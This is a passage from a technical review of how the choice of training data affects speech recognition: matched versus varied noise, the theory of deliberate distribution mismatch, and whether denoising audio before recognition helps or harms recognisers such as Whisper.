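Training with echoes from real rooms beat training with simulated ones by 1.8 points on distant speech, but adding noises to the training data reduced that gap to 0.2. Crude simulation was therefore good enough once the data also varied in another way. The telephone results help distinguish the effect of variety from that of degradation. Training only on echoing speech made telephone recognition worse than training only on the original recordings, but training on both made it better.

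None of these experiments cleaned the test audio, so they provide limited evidence on this question. When deployment inputs are raw, people who favor matching would also train on raw data, and both sides would predict that noisy training beats clean training. They disagree about unfamiliar conditions and about what to do when inputs will be cleaned at deployment.

### Four noisy places and six microphones

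Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, tested unfamiliar conditions directly. They used CHiME-3, an earlier challenge in the same series as the dinner-party recordings. For CHiME-3, people read newspaper sentences to a tablet with six microphones on a bus, in a café, in a pedestrian area and beside a street. The training set contains 1,600 of these live recordings and 7,138 simulated ones that combine clean speech with noise from the same kinds of place.

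In one experiment the team trained recognisers on one environment or on three, with no speech enhancement, and tested them in all four. For comparison, they trained recognisers on about the same amount of data drawn from all four environments. The word error rates on live test recordings, in per cent, were:

| Training environments | Bus | Café | Pedestrian area | Street | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
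| Bus | 45.6 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 17.7 | 30.8 |
| Café | 44.3 | 23.2 | 18.8 | 16.9 | 25.8 |
| Pedestrian area | 43.9 | 23.5 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 25.6 |
| Street | 40.3 | 28.6 | 22.3 | 16.1 | 26.8 |
| All four (a quarter of the data) | 40.5 | 23.5 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 24.3 |
| All but bus | 35.5 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 19.9 |
| All but café | 32.9 | 20.9 | 15.5 | 12.3 | 20.4 |
| All but pedestrian area | 32.6 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
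| All but street | 33.1 | 18.9 | 15.1 | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| All four (three quarters of the data) | 32.8 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 19.5 |

When a recogniser was trained in only one environment, the choice of environment could matter a great deal. In the café, the recogniser trained on the bus had an error rate ten points higher than the one trained in the café. But even then, matching the training environment to the test environment did not always work best, since the bus-trained recogniser had the highest error rate on the bus.

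With three training environments, leaving out the test environment raised the error rate much less. Compared with training on the same amount of data from all four, the increase was 2.8 points on the bus, 2.2 in the pedestrian area, 1.5 in the café and 0.5 on the street. Vincent and colleagues concluded that the environment barely matters once the training data contains several, which is a little strong for the bus and the pedestrian area. But leaving out the café raised the pedestrian-area error rate almost as much as leaving out the pedestrian area itself, so the mismatch between training and test environments doesn't fully explain the 2.2-point increase.

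The team also trained a network that separates speech from noise, and varied its training environments in the same way. The street was the best single training environment when the network was tested in the café or the pedestrian area. In the café, the error rate was 11.8% after training on the street and 13.2% after training in the café itself.

They tried to predict which environments would transfer by fitting a statistical model $M_r$ to the noise in each recording $r$. They then measured how well that model fitted the noise $y_{r'}$ in another recording, relative to later noise $y_r$ from its own:

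$$\text{LLR}(r' \mid r) = \log P(y_{r'} \mid M_r) - \log P(y_r \mid M_r)$$

A score of zero means the model fits the new noise as well as the noise it was trained on. Models of café noise scored 0.2 on the street, but models of street noise scored −10.0 in the café. The team thinks this is probably because some environments have more variable noise than others. A model of highly variable noise also covers steadier noise, but a model of steady noise assigns very low probability to anything more variable. This supports collecting training data where noise varies most.

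The recognisers' results partly support this. Training them in the café instead of on the street made them only 0.7 points worse on the street, while training them on the street instead of in the café made them 5.4 points worse in the café. Across all the pairs, however, Vincent and colleagues found no useful relation between these scores and word error rates, and the separation network did better in the café when trained on the street than when trained in the café.

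The team trained a recogniser on recordings from each of the tablet's six microphones and tested each recogniser on all six. On the test recordings, training on the same microphone was best only for the one on the tablet's back. For one of the front microphones, matched training gave the highest error rate, 18.9%, compared with 16.8% for training on its neighbour. The back microphone picked up much less speech relative to noise, and on its recordings matched training gave an error rate of 64.5%, compared with 69.6% to 75.5% for training on the others. All six microphones were of the same make and type, so the results are weak evidence about a switch to quite different hardware.

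The number of microphones at deployment mattered far more. A recogniser trained on unprocessed audio from one microphone had an error rate of 22.8% when tested on a single microphone. Combining microphones with BeamformIt, the beamformer from the dinner-party experiment, lowered the rate to between 17.2% and 19.8% with two microphones, 14.9% with three and 11.3% with five. These figures compare ways of cleaning audio at deployment, so they do not show how to treat the training data.

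Vincent and colleagues trained their recogniser on unprocessed speech, although the test audio was beamformed, because this worked better than training on enhanced speech. Under the matching rule, enhanced speech should have worked better, as it did in the dinner-party experiment when the test audio was strongly cleaned. With milder cleaning by BeamformIt in that experiment, matched training was ahead by only 0.6 points. When cleaning is mild and leaves few artefacts, the extra variety of raw audio may help more than matching the test audio.

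Simulated recordings were nearly as useful as live ones for training speech recognisers. Vincent and colleagues cite a challenge team whose error rate on live test speech rose by only a relative 4% when it discarded all the live training data. However, cleaning can expose flaws in a simulation. One kind of beamformer needs to know the exact direction a voice comes from, which echoes blur, and the CHiME-3 simulation left out echoes. This beamformer cut the error rate on simulated speech from 18.7% to 10.8%, but only to 18.2% on live speech. A developer who used it to clean simulated training data would get much cleaner speech than it produces in deployment.

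### Whisper and audio from the web

In 2018, Google applied the same approach on a far larger scale. *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training* describes a single recogniser trained on 162,000 hours of speech from several applications, with artificial noise and other distortions added to every utterance. The recogniser did almost as well as versions tuned to particular applications, and better than them in new conditions.

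In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web. They kept the audio varied, including segments with no speech, and added no artificial noise. They filtered the transcripts heavily because they judged that variety in audio quality makes a model more robust but variety in transcript quality does not. They removed transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, for example because they had no capital letters or commas. They also removed near-duplicates and pairs in which the audio and text were in different languages, but kept foreign speech with English text as translation data. After training a first model, they inspected the sources on which it made the most errors and dropped those with misaligned or partial transcripts.

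Noise in the audio doesn't change the correct transcript, but a bad transcript trains the model to give a wrong answer. For example, many web transcripts that passed the filters name the speaker, so early Whisper models guessed at speakers' names and were nearly always wrong. The team fixed this with a short final round of training on transcripts without names.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper, a speech model trained on varied audio, with a version of an earlier model, wav2vec 2.0, that was trained on audiobooks. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings. On other collections Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average, and on the CHiME recordings of dinner parties its error rate was 25.5%, against 65.8% for wav2vec 2.0. The team also added pub noise to audiobook speech. Many models trained mainly on audiobooks beat Whisper when the noise was faint and the speech still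 resembled their training data, but all of them did worse than Whisper once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 10 decibels.

Whisper was trained on far more transcribed speech than its rivals, and its speech was also more varied, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. No one trained a second Whisper on a denoised copy of the same audio, which would test the case for uncleaned data directly.

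*Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about how Whisper copes with noise. The researchers froze the model and trained a small classifier to identify 50 kinds of background sound from its internal activity. The classifier was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% and 78.5% for classifiers built in the same way on two other speech models. Information about the background faded in the deeper layers of the other models, but not in Whisper. Whisper was also more robust to the sounds the classifier could identify easily. One would expect this of a model that adjusts to the noise instead of discarding it, although a correlation cannot prove that Whisper uses the information. Gong and colleagues add that training a model to ignore noise remains sensible when data is scarce.

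Whisper's approach has since become a standard option. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, treats scale and diversity as a possible substitute for careful curation. Other factors besides the amount of data also matter. *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (2025) compares systems that detect chosen words, built on two pre-trained audio networks, one trained on much more data and the other trained with extra noise. The systems built on the noise-trained network did better at every level of white noise and pub noise, which surprised the researchers. The added noise may not be the reason, because the networks also differed in design and the best system built on the noise-trained network led on other test collections too.

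### The cost of variety

Advocates of matching object that many conditions in a varied training set will never occur in deployment. Learning them takes training time and may use capacity the model needs for the conditions that do occur. Zorila and colleagues reached an error rate of 42.3% with 308 hours of training data, compared with 45.1% for the earlier system trained on 4,500 hours, though the two systems differed in more than their data.

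Training on varied data need not take longer. Ko and colleagues trained one recogniser on original recordings and another on a mixed set twice as large, with half as many passes, so both processed the same number of hours. The one trained on mixed data still did better on both tests. Larger collections do bring diminishing returns. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper on samples of their data, the average English error rate was 30.5% with 3,405 hours, 10.9% with 54,486 hours and 9.9% with all 681,070. A developer who needs only English could get most of the benefit by training on about 8% of the data.

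Varied data does reduce accuracy on the intended task, but the loss can be small. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, adding the original recordings to the simulated echo lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on distant speech, where they were irrelevant, and raised it by 1.5 points on telephone speech. On those figures, the specialised recogniser is the better choice only if distant speech makes up more than about 58% of what it will transcribe. A model trained on varied data is also a good starting point for a specialised one. Google's recogniser needed only 10 hours of speech from a new application to equal a model trained from scratch on 70 times as much.

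Variety seems to hurt small models more than large ones, as Storkey's straight-line example suggested. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper models trained on many languages and tasks with models trained on English alone with the same amount of computation. Small models made fewer errors in English when trained only on English, but large models did better with the mixture. Languages differ far more than background noises do, so the penalty for varied noise is probably smaller. Even the smallest Whisper, with 39 million parameters, roughly equalled the best audiobook-trained model on other kinds of speech, although its error rate on clean audiobooks was 6.7%.

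## The case for a deliberate mismatch

In the CHiME-3 experiments, a network that separated speech from noise worked better in the café after training on street noise than after training on café noise. The case for a deliberate mismatch is that developers could get such gains on purpose, because a model learns more from some examples than from others, and the most useful ones may rarely turn up in deployment. On this view, developers should choose training data for what a model can learn from it, even if it looks unlike deployment data.

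Most of the theory behind this view concerns covariate shift, where every input keeps its right answer.

### Two unrelated kinds of input

Suppose that 90% of deployment inputs are of one kind and 10% are of another, and that examples of one kind teach a model nothing about the other. Suppose also that the error on each kind is $1/n$ after $n$ examples of it. With $n_1$ common and $n_2$ rare examples, the overall error is

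$$E = \frac{0.9}{n_1} + \frac{0.1}{n_2}$$

A developer who can afford 1,000 training examples might divide them in several ways.

| Common examples | Rare examples | Error on common kind | Error on rare kind | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 0.0011 | 0.0200 | 0.0029 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
| 750 | 250 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 | **0.0016** |
| 500 | 500 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

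The matched split, 900 common examples to 100 rare ones, does no better than an equal one. At the matched split, one more rare example lowers the overall error nine times as much as one more common example, so swapping common examples for rare ones reduces the error. Swapping helps until both have the same effect, when $0.9/n_1^2 = 0.1/n_2^2$. The best numbers are therefore proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of three to one. At that ratio, 800 examples do as well as 1,000 matched ones.

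The developer does not need to know the deployment proportions exactly. The 750/250 split beats the 900/100 split if the rare kind makes up more than about 3.6% of deployment.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same problem as an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history, then generalises it. Suppose the error on each kind of question falls as $1/n^{\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples of that kind. If a kind makes up a fraction $p$ of deployment, its best share of the training data is proportional to $p^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. When $\alpha$ is 1/2, the best training split for the exam is about 81 to 19, which lowers the error by only 3%. The gain is larger when there are many rare kinds. With one common kind, 99 rare ones and an $\alpha$ of 0.28, the best mix can save up to about a quarter of the examples. In all these cases, the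 mismatch lowers the error by a constant factor but doesn't change the rate at which it falls as the training set grows.

When a model memorises separate facts, by contrast, a mismatch can improve the rate at which error falls with more data. Suppose a model gets a fact right if it met the fact in training and wrong otherwise, and there are at least as many facts as training examples. Matched training keeps repeating the common facts, which teaches the model nothing new. The best mix spreads its examples more evenly and leaves out the very rarest facts. If the $k$-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1.5}$, the error falls as $N^{-1/3}$ with $N$ matched examples and as $N^{-1/2}$ with the best mix. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data with matched training and four times as much with the best mix.

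Medvedev and colleagues also trained a language model of about 50 million parameters to apply chains of made-up functions to a digit. A few of the 100,000 functions were far more common in the test than the rest. One training set matched the test, and the other replaced 30% of the matched data with single-function exercises that drew on all the functions equally. On chains of ten functions, the model reached a 6.5% error rate after 1.7 billion tokens (pieces of text) with the exercises, compared with 4.1 billion on matched data alone. The exercises were also much simpler than the test problems, so the more even mix of functions may not explain the whole gain.

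### When matching the proportions is best

Matching is best if, at the matched split, one more example lowers the overall error by the same amount whatever its kind. This is true when all kinds are equally common and equally hard, or when more examples of any kind make no difference.

A less obvious case is an error that falls with the logarithm of $n$. One more example then lowers the error on its kind by about $c/n$, where $c$ is the same for every kind. A kind that makes up a fraction $p$ of deployment has $pN$ matched examples, so one more lowers the overall error by about $p \times c/(pN) = c/N$, whatever $p$ is. But a real error rate can't follow a logarithmic curve all the way to zero examples, where the curve goes to infinity.

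Medvedev and colleagues use this fact to prove that some mismatched mix almost always beats the matched one. The theorem covers three or more unrelated kinds of input, at least one of which the model learns better with more examples. A deployment mix picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. With only two kinds of input, the result can fail. For example, if a model has to memorise two facts from two training examples, matching is best whatever the frequencies of the facts.

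The theorem gives no minimum size for the gain, so "almost always" includes cases where the gain is too small to matter.

### The dual distribution

A mismatch can also help when a single function relates all the inputs to their answers. Consider a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, where the training answers have random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Least-squares fitting estimates the slope $\theta$ from training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. At a deployment input $x$, the expected squared error due to a wrong slope is

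$$\frac{x^2 \sigma^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Suppose every deployment input is 0.5 or −0.5. Ten training examples at those points give an error of $0.1\sigma^2$. Ten examples at 1 and −1 give $0.025\sigma^2$, because noise of a given size tilts the fitted line less when the points are further out. Neither error depends on the slope $\theta$, so the distant points are better for every line.

González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that mismatched training can win in much more general cases, again whatever the target function (the true relation between inputs and answers). The training distribution that gives the lowest expected error for a given test distribution $P_S$ is its "dual distribution":

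$$P_R^* = \arg\min_{P_R} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{error on inputs from } P_S \text{ after training on inputs from } P_R\big]$$

The expectation averages over training sets, noise and target functions. González's thesis, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, derives the error for models that add up fixed features of the input, such as sines and cosines, with adjustable weights. If the model can represent the target function exactly, the expected squared error at $x$ is

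$$\sigma^2\left(1 + z(x)^{\top} (Z^{\top} Z)^{-1} z(x)\right)$$

where $z(x)$ lists the features of $x$ and each row of $Z$ lists the features of one training input. As with the line, the error depends on where the training inputs are and not on the target function.

In one regression example, the deployment inputs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, cut off at −1 and 1. The model had 21 parameters and 500 training examples. Training on inputs from the same bell curve gave an expected error of $1.0440\sigma^2$, while training on inputs spread evenly between −0.97 and 0.97 gave $1.0429\sigma^2$. No model can get below $\sigma^2$, so the mismatch removed 2.5% of the error above that minimum.

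The gain can be much larger with the dual distribution itself. For a three-parameter model with 100 examples, training on it lowered the error by 0.5% when deployment inputs were spread evenly, 21.4% when they followed a narrow bell curve, and 46.3% when they followed an exponential distribution.

The dual distribution can include inputs that never occur in deployment. In an example with five possible inputs, two parameters and three training examples, it put 42% of its probability on two such inputs. Two of the three deployment inputs gave the model the same information, so a matched training set had a one-in-three chance of leaving the parameters undetermined. The dual distribution reduced that chance to about 18%.

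However, an arbitrary mismatch usually hurts. *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* compares pairs drawn from 31 distributions on a classification task. The mismatched training set performed better than the matched one in most runs for only 14% of the pairs. In a similar regression test, the figure was 21%.

The line example also depends on the relation staying straight out to 1. If it curves, distant training points can make the model's predictions worse, as in Storkey's example of a line fitted to curved data. A developer who wants to benefit from a mismatch therefore needs to know something about the model's limits as well as the deployment inputs.

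### Choosing which handwritten digits to train on

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extends the analysis to real images. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from that input's similarity to each training input, and some very wide neural networks behave the same way. The paper derives a formula for kernel regression's average error under any pair of training and test distributions. The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous, but the formula agreed closely with the paper's experiments.

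The formula starts from the error when both distributions are the same and adds a correction. To compute the correction, one first finds functions $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that are uncorrelated on the training inputs and have a mean square of 1 there. An overlap matrix then records how they behave on the test distribution $\tilde{p}$:

$$O_{ij} = \int \tilde{p}(x)\, \phi_i(x)\, \phi_j(x)\, dx$$

If the distributions match, $O$ is the identity matrix and the correction is zero. If they differ, the correction can be positive or negative, depending on the target function and the number of examples.

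Canatar and colleagues tried a deliberate mismatch on images of handwritten eights and nines. Every image was equally likely to appear in the test, but they adjusted each image's chance of entering a training set of 30 to minimise the predicted error. The resulting distribution gave more weight to typical digits, close to the average of their class, and it also lowered the error in experiments.

But the best training distributions became flatter as the training set grew, and one that was best for a small set could be worse than uniform sampling for a larger one. A developer who optimises the mix in a small trial could therefore choose badly for the full training run. The method also requires developers to know the exact test distribution, which they rarely do.

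The direction of the shift also matters. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyses a type of linear regression in which inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Training inputs that vary more than deployment inputs in the low-variance directions can make the error fall at a faster rate than matched inputs do. If they vary less in those directions, far more of the mismatched data is needed to improve the rate at all.

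### Whether a better learner removes the benefit

These results mostly hold the learning method fixed, so perhaps the mismatch only makes up for a poor method, and a better one would do best on matched data. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, tests this by allowing the best efficient learner for each training distribution. A learner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

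Much of cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do exist, there are problems that an efficient learner can solve when trained on a different distribution from the test distribution, but not when trained on the test distribution itself.

In the proof, Pérez-Guijarro builds such a problem from functions that each have a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function easily, but without it the outputs look random. The inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and all $2^n$ strings are equally likely in the test. Pérez-Guijarro changes each function at $n$ special inputs so that its outputs there give the key. A learner trained on those inputs can find the key and then compute the whole function. A training example drawn from the test distribution is one of the special inputs with probability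 $n/2^n$, which is less than one in $10^{27}$ for $n = 100$, so efficient learners trained on matched data do hardly better than guessing.

The restriction to efficient learners is essential, because a learner with enough time could identify the function from a manageable number of matched examples. Pérez-Guijarro concedes that the example depends on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural examples exist.

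*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived example. Each input is a string of 1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of the values at certain unknown positions. If the values are random and some answers are wrong, researchers widely believe that no efficient method can find the positions, because no single value is correlated with the answer. If most of the values are 1, the answer is usually 1, and a −1 at one of the unknown positions tends to flip it, which makes those positions easier to find.

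Researchers trained a small neural network to learn a rule that depended on 25 of the 50 values in each string. It learned the rule for random strings when half of its training strings were random and the other half were made up mostly of 1s, but not when it trained on either type alone. A developer can build this mixture without knowing which values matter.

Both results concern problems that are practically impossible with matched data. They do not address modest gains such as the 20% in the two-kinds example, but those gains do not depend on a poor learner either. The 750/250 split is still the best one even if $1/n$ is the lowest error that any method can reach on each kind.

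### How often inputs appear and how they look

Most of these mismatches change how often each kind of input appears in training. Filtering does the same, for example by removing low-quality pages from web text, so the results apply to it fairly directly. In the two-kinds example, a filter that removes the rare kind moves the mix in the wrong direction.

Filtering also reduces the amount of data. Suppose the developer has only 900 common and 100 rare examples. To reach the three-to-one ratio, they must discard 600 common examples. Training on the remaining 400 gives an error of 0.0040, twice that of the full set. A pool of 10,000 examples with the same nine-to-one split would supply a full 1,000 at the three-to-one ratio, 750 common and 250 rare. This kind of filter therefore helps only when the developer has more data than the training budget allows them to use.

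Denoising changes how each input looks and can also change which answer goes with a given input, as in the earlier calculation with one noisy input. *Shift is Good* mentions cleaner training data as another possible source of benefit, separate from the effect of proportions that it analyses.

One example from Canatar and colleagues does come close to denoising. Deployment inputs varied in 120 directions, and the answer depended mainly on 40 of these and slightly on another 20. With fewer than about 60 training examples, training on inputs that varied only in the 40 main directions worked better than training on inputs that varied in all 60 relevant ones, because the model had less to learn. With many more examples it worked worse, because the model never learned the effect of the other 20.

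Even here, the training answers came from the simplified inputs, whereas a denoised recording keeps its original transcript. The dinner-party experiment tested mismatches in which the transcript stayed the same, and matching mostly gave better results.

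## Does cleaning the input at deployment help or harm the model?

The matching rule starts from the assumption that the deployment cleaner will be used. That was reasonable in the dinner-party experiment, because stronger cleaning of the test audio helped every recogniser. With other cleaners, recognisers often make more errors on the cleaned audio than on the noisy original. A developer can then switch the cleaner off, in which case training on raw audio follows from both the matching rule and the case for variety.

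### Residual noise and artefacts

A denoiser removes noise, which a recogniser may have learned to handle, and adds artefacts, which were probably absent from its training data. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, measured the two separately by writing the enhanced signal as a sum:

$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{noise}} + e_{\text{artif}}$$

Computing the parts requires the original speech and noise, so the method works only on recordings that researchers mixed themselves. The first part, $s_{\text{target}}$, is as much of $\hat{s}$ as can be built by adding scaled and slightly delayed copies of the speech. The residual noise, $e_{\text{noise}}$, is the further part that can be built by also using copies of the noise. The artefact, $e_{\text{artif}}$, is the remainder, which no combination of these copies could have produced.

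By this definition, a raw recording has no artefacts. The output of a beamformer has almost none, because a beamformer only adds up delayed microphone signals. Iwamoto and colleagues suspected that artefacts caused most of the damage, partly because beamformers were already known to help recognition.

Researchers trained a recogniser on noisy speech and found that it made slightly more errors on speech cleaned by a neural network than on the raw audio. They then increased or reduced the artefacts introduced by the cleaning and the noise it left behind, and ran the recogniser again. Reducing the artefacts greatly lowered the word error rate, while reducing the residual noise made little difference. Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, found the same when a second person was talking in the background.

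This test slightly exaggerates the harm artefacts do compared with residual noise. Going by the ratios Ochiai and colleagues report, the artefacts had about four times the power of the residual noise, so shrinking both by the same percentage removed much more artefact than noise. Their comparison of different cleaners is more convincing. In the table, higher ratios mean less error in the signal.

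| Input to the recogniser | Speech relative to all errors | Signal relative to artefacts | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw noisy audio | 0.2 dB | no artefacts | 15.9% |
| Standard cleaner | 10.5 dB | 11.6 dB | 16.6% |
| Cleaner trained to minimise all errors equally | 12.0 dB | 14.0 dB | 14.8% |
| Cleaner trained with an extra penalty on artefacts | 11.3 dB | 16.7 dB | 13.0% |
| Standard cleaner, with some raw audio mixed back in | 6.3 dB | 16.7 dB | 13.0% |

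The last two signals differ greatly in total error, but they have the same level of artefacts and gave the same word error rate. Noise still matters, since the raw audio has no artefacts and gave a higher word error rate than either.

### Denoising in front of large recognisers

Whisper and similar recognisers were trained on a lot of noisy speech, so they should gain less from a denoiser. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When De-noising Hurts* for EkaCare, an Indian company that transcribes medical consultations. Employees recorded 500 mock consultations. The team ran four recognisers on them in ten conditions: as recorded, and with three levels each of hospital background noise, short sounds such as beeps and slamming doors, and white noise. They transcribed every version both with and without first running it through MetricGAN+, a denoiser trained to raise scores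 for perceived sound quality.

Denoising increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. The median increase was 3.3 points. These are the error rates in two of the conditions, using a version of word error rate that ignores differences such as "5mg" and "five milligrams":

| Recogniser | Background noise at 10 dB, raw | Denoised | Loudest white noise, raw | Denoised |
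|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82% | 25.83% | 16.19% | 51.11% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 10.86% | 16.79% | 15.58% | 27.48% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.34% | 12.32% | 11.20% | 57.77% |
| EkaCare's Parrotlet-a | 4.22% | 9.24% | 7.69% | 22.46% |

Background noise caused few errors for a denoiser to fix. Whisper's error rate was 8.82% at 10 decibels and 6.54% at 50 decibels, where the noise is very faint, so even a perfect denoiser could probably have lowered the rate by only two or three points. White noise caused more errors, yet denoising did the most harm there. Denoising also raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points on recordings with no added noise, which suggests that it damaged the speech itself.

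In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) tested a newer cleaner, SAM-Audio, which isolates whatever sound a text prompt describes. They ran five sizes of Whisper on 929 clips from Bengali travel videos and 824 noisy English clips. Cleaning raised the error rate in all ten cases. The largest Whisper went from 65.83% to 77.35% on the Bengali clips, and the second smallest went from 10.53% to 21.66% on the English ones. Yet by a standard measure of signal quality, SAM-Audio had brought 72% of the English clips closer to the clean originals. Closeness to clean speech is therefore a poor predictor of whether a cleaner will help a recogniser, as the artefact experiments also suggest.

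Six of the ten error rates were already above 100% before cleaning. The largest Whisper model, for example, had an error rate of 119% on English, although a much smaller version made few errors on the same clips, so the 119% looks more like a fault in the set-up than the effect of difficult audio. The other four error rates were usable as starting points, and cleaning raised them by between 9 and 12 percentage points.

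Both studies used off-the-shelf, single-microphone cleaners, and Chondhekar and colleagues tested only one cleaner, on artificial noise without echo. More importantly for the choice of training data, neither team retrained a recogniser on the cleaned audio. They compared $E(0, 0)$ with $E(0, D)$, two cells in the same row of the four-cell table. The results are good evidence against putting an untested denoiser in front of an existing recogniser, but they cannot show how a recogniser trained on that denoiser's output would have performed.

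### Where deployment cleaning helps

Cleaning helps most when a recogniser was trained on clean speech. Fan, Yi and colleagues (2020) measured this for Mandarin in *Gated Recurrent Fusion with Joint Training Framework for Robust End-to-End Speech Recognition*. Cleaning noisy test audio cut the character error rate of a recogniser trained on clean speech from 53.33% to 24.06%. For a recogniser trained on both clean and noisy speech, it cut the rate only from 16.71% to 16.63%. When the test audio was already clean, cleaning it raised both recognisers' error rates by more than three percentage points.

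Some researchers conclude that a good enough cleaner makes noisy training data unnecessary. *Towards Decoupling Frontend Enhancement and Backend Recognition in Monaural Robust ASR* (2024) describes a system that feeds the output of a strong single-microphone cleaner to a recogniser trained only on clean speech. The system outperformed those trained on noisy speech and achieved the best result on the single-microphone version of CHiME-4, the successor to CHiME-3. *Elevating Robust Multi-Talker ASR by Decoupling Speaker Separation and Speech Recognition* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping voices. It argues that training on enhanced speech ties a recogniser to one cleaner, so developers have to retrain the recogniser to benefit from a better one.

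Training on clean speech would satisfy the matching rule if a perfect cleaner processed the deployment audio. Imperfect cleaners leave that audio noisier than the training audio, but the gap narrows as cleaners improve. The cleaners that Deng and colleagues used in 2000 were too weak to narrow it enough, and their recogniser trained on clean speech did badly on cleaned audio.

Cleaning at deployment is much more useful with extra microphones, because the differences between their recordings provide further evidence of what the person said. Array cleaners such as guided source separation use these differences. A single-microphone cleaner works from the same recording as the recogniser, so it can add only what it learned from its own training data.

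*ctPuLSE* (Wang, 2024) compares cleaning that uses one microphone with cleaning that uses six, on live CHiME-4 recordings. Every test used the same strong speech recogniser, which had been trained on noisy and clean speech and was not retrained on cleaned audio. Its word error rate on the raw recordings was 4.47%. The ranges below cover several versions of each cleaner.

| Cleaner's training data | One microphone | Six microphones |
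|---|---|---|
| Simulated recordings only | 4.44–5.24% | 46.71–74.22% |
| Simulated and live recordings | 3.04–3.78% | 1.56–1.77% |

Live recordings have no clean original to train a cleaner on. Wang instead used the cleaned signal from a microphone worn close to the speaker's mouth. The raw signal from that microphone gave an error rate of 1.49%, so the best six-microphone cleaners removed nearly all the errors caused by distance and noise. Even single-microphone cleaning helped here without retraining, so the results with MetricGAN+ and SAM-Audio do not hold for every cleaner.

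The upper right cell shows that more microphones can also make results much worse. The six-microphone cleaners trained only on simulated recordings gave an error rate of about 1.3% on simulated test audio, but failed on live audio. A neural cleaner is also trained on data, so a mismatch between that data and deployment can harm it just as it can harm a recogniser.

### Training the recogniser on cleaned speech

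The obvious remedy for artefacts is to train the recogniser on them. In *Bridging the Gap Between Monaural Speech Enhancement and Recognition*, Wang, Tan and Wang (2019) mixed speech with segments from a collection of 10,000 noises to make 157,036 training utterances. They trained one recogniser on this noisy speech and another on the same utterances after a neural network had cleaned them. They call the second approach "distortion-independent" modelling. Cleaning so many noises produces a wide range of distortions, and they hoped the recogniser would learn from these to cope with distortions in general.

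They tested these and two other recognisers on noises from CHiME-2, an earlier challenge, and on babble and cafeteria noise. The average word error rates, in per cent, were:

| Training audio | CHiME-2 noises, raw | CHiME-2 noises, cleaned | Babble and cafeteria, raw | Babble and cafeteria, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with no added noise | 51.6 | 22.5 | 70.2 | 45.6 |
| CHiME-2 noises | 8.7 | 11.2 | 32.0 | 34.8 |
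| 10,000 noises | 10.7 | 11.3 | 25.5 | 32.8 |
| 10,000 noises, cleaned | 12.6 | 9.2 | 33.9 | 24.8 |

The last two rows are a better test of the matching rule than the dinner-party experiment, because the two training sets contain the same utterances and differ only in cleaning. When the test audio was cleaned, training on cleaned speech lowered the error rate by 2.1 points on the CHiME-2 noises and 8.0 points on the others. When the test audio was raw, training on cleaned speech raised the error rate by 1.9 and 8.4 points, respectively. Of these two recognisers, the one trained on cleaned speech is better only if the cleaner runs on more than about half of the audio.

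A developer can also avoid the mismatch by not cleaning at all. The recogniser trained on 10,000 noises had error rates of 10.7% and 25.5% on raw audio. Cleaning both the training and test audio lowered these by only 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points, to 9.2% and 24.8%. On the CHiME-2 noises, the best result came from training on those same noises and leaving all the audio raw.

Wang and colleagues also tested their distortion-independent recogniser with two cleaners that had not produced its training data. On the CHiME-2 noises, its error rates were 11.1% and 11.0%, compared with 12.6% on raw audio. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a recogniser would not need retraining when a better cleaner became available. But the recogniser trained on uncleaned noisy speech had a slightly lower error rate without any cleaner. The distortion-independent recogniser worked better with the new cleaners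 in a second set of tests, on speech without echo. In babble, its error rate was 10.6% with one of them, compared with 12.0% with the cleaner used in training.

### Adding cleaned copies to the noisy data

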